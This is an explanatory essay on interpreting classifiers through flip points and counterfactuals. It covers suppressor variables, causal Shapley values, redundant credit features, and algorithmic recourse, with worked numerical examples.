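The outcome depends only on s. The best model subtracts the second channel from the first, because x₁ − x₂ = s. If it predicts one class when s is positive and the other when s is negative, its boundary is the line x₁ = x₂.

For the recording (3, 1), the closest flip point is (2, 2), so the flip vector is (−1, 1). Every other flip vector lies on the same line, so the first component gives the two channels loadings of size 0.71 with opposite signs. The channels tie in the ranking, although the second is unrelated to the outcome. The model uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first, and statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

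| | Signal s | Noise n | x₁ | x₂ | Distance from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Closest flip point | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Signal removed, noise unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row shows that only the first channel would change if the brain signal disappeared and the heart kept beating as before. The closest flip point is nearer because it also doubles the noise, which adds little distance but has no connection with the outcome.

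A suppressor can even rank first. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two classes have different averages in channel 1 and identical averages in channel 2, the suppressor, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, so the flip loadings would be 0.45 for channel 1 and 0.89 for channel 2. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation would put channel 1 first, with a loading of about 0.92, but the suppressor would still have a loading of about 0.39.

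Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. For linear models, they propose computing the covariance between each feature and the model's output instead. In the heartbeat example, the output is s, which varies together with x₁ but not with x₂, so the second channel correctly gets zero. An auditor could similarly check a neural network by correlating each feature with the score difference, although this would miss nonlinear relationships.

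### Is a suppressor a mistake in the ranking?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extend the argument to closest flips. They derive the nearest boundary point for a similar two-feature problem and show that reaching it changes the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. With the values in their illustration, their formula gives a very slightly larger change in the suppressor than in the informative feature.

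They also analyzed many other explanation methods. LIME, integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP all gave the suppressor some importance, as did randomly shuffling a feature to see how much accuracy drops. Agreement between a flip ranking and LIME or SHAP therefore wouldn't show that the top features are related to the outcome. The methods that gave the suppressor zero all used the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

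Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which makes a large loading on a suppressor an error. Janzing and colleagues ask what changes the algorithm's output, and by that standard the loading is correct. More accurate flip points would not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups are answering different questions.

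The suppressor influences the classifier's decision, because changing it changes the output, but it doesn't influence the outcome that the classifier is meant to predict. Wilming and colleagues blur this distinction when they warn that a reader could wrongly conclude that the suppressor causally influences the decision. In the heartbeat example, disconnecting the second channel would make the predictions worse, so a ranking that left it out would be a poor guide to the model.

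Yousefzadeh and O'Leary want their analysis to answer questions about both the network and the data. They usually write about features that influence the network, which fits Janzing and colleagues' approach, but in 2019 they also recommended principal component analysis of flip points as a way "to gain insight about the dataset". A suppressor is a serious problem for that purpose. Later in the same paper, they say they are not focused on drawing conclusions about the data, which is the safer position.

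It is unclear how often suppressors distort rankings in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) finds that many methods fail to reject them in simulations, but notes that the effect in real applications is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. Two later papers, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), stress that the problem affects popular methods generally. None of these papers measures the effect in a flip matrix from credit or income data. Several FICO features measure overlapping aspects of missed payments, so a network could plausibly use one to correct another, which might contribute to the odd signs of the delinquency loadings.

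### Breakfast and diabetes

Removing features with no statistical link to the outcome is not enough to leave only causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, although the patient has ignored instructions not to eat breakfast. In their simplified example, the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and what they eat that morning has no effect on whether they do.

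Given these numbers, the most accurate classifier predicts diabetes when G − 0.4C is above about 109.3. For flips to "diabetes", the loadings are 0.93 for glucose and −0.37 for carbohydrates. The carbohydrate loading is negative because a large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading, so the classifier requires a higher reading before it predicts diabetes. The negative loading does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

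Glucose has the larger loading and is strongly associated with diabetes, but it isn't a cause either, so neither of the classifier's two features causes the outcome. In this example, diabetes raises glucose, and lowering one morning's reading would not cure the disease.

| | Glucose | Carbohydrates | G − 0.4C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's actual record | 130 | 60 | 106 | No diabetes |
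| Carbohydrate entry edited to 50 | 130 | 50 | 110 | Diabetes |
| Patient eats 50 instead of 60 | 126 | 50 | 106 | No diabetes |

Editing the carbohydrate entry changes the prediction, so the claim about the model is true. But eating less at breakfast doesn't change the prediction, because it also lowers glucose by 4, which cancels out the effect of the lower carbohydrate entry.

Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses a causal graph to remove such misleading associations. When it measures the importance of carbohydrates, it treats glucose as if an experimenter had set it, so the glucose level no longer depends on its usual causes and carbohydrates get no importance. The calculation assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones, which is rarely a safe assumption with data about people. Martin and Haufe argue that no method that uses only the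 data and the model can solve the problem in general, because it is usually impossible to determine causes from observations alone.

They also object to the simpler remedy of relating each feature to the outcome separately, because two features can be informative only in combination. This objection is correct. For example, if the outcome is whether two coin tosses match, neither toss is informative alone, but together they determine the outcome. Their own example, the product of two coin tosses coded as 0 or 1, doesn't quite show this, because the product can be 1 only if each toss is 1, so each toss has some association with it.

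### Nearly identical credit features

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary dropped three redundant features from the FICO data. These features had ranked highest in the full network, but a network without them predicted slightly better. They were the months since the most recent account opened, the number of accounts ever at least 90 days late, and the number of credit inquiries in the last six months excluding the past week. The last is almost a copy of another feature, which also counts inquiries from the past week.

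Removing the three features reduced the condition number of the training data from 653 to 59. (This number is high when some columns are nearly combinations of others.)

O'Leary and Yousefzadeh suggest that the dependent features may be "confusing the trained model". As in the earlier example of duplicated features, the training data barely constrain how the network responds when the two inquiry counts differ, so the closest flip may move them apart. It could even make the count that leaves out a week larger than the count that includes it, which is impossible for a real person.

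The high ranking of these features is therefore poor evidence that they cause people to miss payments. But if a network stays as accurate without them, that is not evidence against a causal effect. Even if credit inquiries did lead to missed payments, a network could drop one of two nearly identical inquiry features and predict just as well from the other.

Even a single, clean measure of inquiries would not show whether applying for credit causes missed payments. People who are short of money may apply for several loans and later miss payments, without the applications causing the missed payments. A lender could test whether applying has its own effect by inviting a random group of customers to apply for a second card, then comparing their repayment with that of customers it did not invite. Without an experiment, an analyst would need data on people's finances before they applied and a good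 reason to believe that the data left out no other common cause of applications and missed payments.

### Working hours and race

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary make a claim about causes in the world in one place, their discussion of person 53 in the income data. They write that working hours and type of employer seem to have an "obvious causal relationship" with income, but that the influence of race should be questioned.

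The conclusion that weekly hours affect pay may well be right, since many people are paid by the hour. But it comes from knowledge of the world. The flip vector records changes in hours, employer and race in the same way, without showing which of them are causes. Weekly hours hardly change, so a reader who took the size of an entry as the strength of a cause would conclude that hours have little effect.

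Questioning the influence of race is reasonable, but the concern is mainly about how the network *should* treat people. Race could affect income if employers discriminate. A network that had learned this pattern would describe the world accurately, but using it to decide who gets a loan could still be unfair. Evidence that race has no causal effect on income would support another objection to the network, but the fairness objection does not depend on it.

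### Acting on a flip vector

People who receive an unfavorable decision usually want to know what they can do about it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactual explanations show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Getting there is difficult because changing one feature often changes others.

In the main example, a lender approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance exceeds $225,000. A person who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank has a total of $200,000. In the original units, the closest flip point adds about $962 to the salary and $4,808 to the balance. The loadings are 0.20 for salary and 0.98 for the balance, so the balance ranks far ahead.

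Suppose that people in this population save 30 percent of their salary, apart from individual differences. Karimi and colleagues use three steps to predict the effects of a $10,000 raise.

1. Work out the individual difference. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so this person has $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
2. Set the salary to its new value, $85,000.
3. Recompute everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 30 percent of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

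| | Salary | Bank balance | Salary plus five times balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Closest flip point | $75,962 | $29,808 | $225,000 |
| $10,000 raise, balance held fixed | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 |
| $10,000 raise, savings respond | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A raise of slightly more than $10,000 is therefore enough. Someone who assumed that the balance would stay the same would calculate a raise of $25,000. Including its effect on savings, an extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the total, half as much as an extra dollar in the bank. The flip vector leaves out this effect, so it puts the ratio of salary to savings at one to five.

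Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the changes in a flip vector is guaranteed to reach the intended flip point only if the changed features do not affect any others. The effect on savings helps the loan applicant, while the effect of breakfast on glucose cancels the intended change. A stronger downstream effect could push the prediction in the wrong direction.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recognize part of this problem. They warn that a constrained flip may not mean much if it changes income but holds net worth constant, and they use pivoted QR to look for dependencies between features. This can show that two features tend to move together, but not which one affects the other. In Karimi and colleagues' example, a raise leads to more savings, but depositing borrowed money wouldn't increase salary, and the correlation between salary and savings doesn't show that the effect runs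 only one way.

### Why person 1 cannot follow the closest flip

For the first person in the FICO file, the downstream effects of changing one feature would move another in the wrong direction. With counts restricted to whole numbers, the closest flip point has four more satisfactory accounts and an average account age of 111 months instead of 84. Opening four new accounts would lower the average age, from 84 months to about 72 if the average covers all 23 of this person's accounts.

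Waiting would raise the average account age, but it would change other features too. After 27 months without opening an account or missing a payment, this person would have an average account age of 111 months, a last delinquency 29 months old, and no accounts opened in the past year. The flip point has a delinquency in the current month and two accounts opened in the past year. It also leaves the total number of accounts almost unchanged at 23, which is fewer than its 24 satisfactory accounts.

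The network might still classify this person as "Good" after 27 months. An auditor could check by entering the record as it would look then, a far more useful test for the person than the closest flip. The auditor would need to work out how each feature changes over time, but that is simple arithmetic for account ages and months since an event.

The external risk estimate is harder to predict, because a person can change it only indirectly, through the risk markers it summarizes. A flip vector can improve several of those markers and leave the estimate unchanged, but FICO would probably recalculate it if they actually improved. One of the pairs that flipped this person's result lowered the estimate, so an improvement in it could conceivably make their result worse in this network.

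### How much a causal model can help

Karimi and colleagues' method searches for the set of actions that takes the least effort, after allowing for their downstream effects. If the causal model is correct, its solution never takes more effort than acting on the nearest flip, provided the person could carry out either plan. They tested it on the German Credit data, measuring the effort of a change relative to the feature's range. For a 32-year-old man whom the model considered risky, the nearest flip meant waiting six years. Their method instead suggested applying the following year for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. This took 42 percent less effort.

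For 50 people with unfavorable predictions, the older approach required on average 39 percent more effort than Karimi and colleagues' approach with logistic regression, and 65 percent more with a decision tree. These figures show how much causal effects could matter, but they depend on the causal model being right. Karimi and colleagues chose the causal graph themselves and estimated its equations by linear regression on the same data, without an experiment to check whether borrowing less shortens the repayment period. The figures also depend on how effort is measured, since people may find a year's wait easier or harder than the scale implies.

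Some features are useless as advice even if the ranking is right about the model. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's 2020 paper opens with an imaginary report on a 40-year-old man with two prior arrests. A model has recommended against bail, and the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation is to make him 45 with one prior arrest. This could help a judge decide whether the model is reasonable, but the man cannot act on it because he cannot undo an arrest.

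To support a claim about the effects of a person's actions, an auditor should therefore list the actions open to that person, predict the full record each would produce, and run the network on those records. These predictions need a causal model, which a lender could test by following applicants who take the suggested steps and later reapply. The advice also assumes that the lender will still be using the same network when they reapply.

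Success would still not show that the feature causes repayment. In the loan example, a person could borrow slightly more than $5,000 from relatives and deposit it, which would push the total past the threshold. The lender's formula would then approve the loan, although the person would be no richer and would have another debt to repay.
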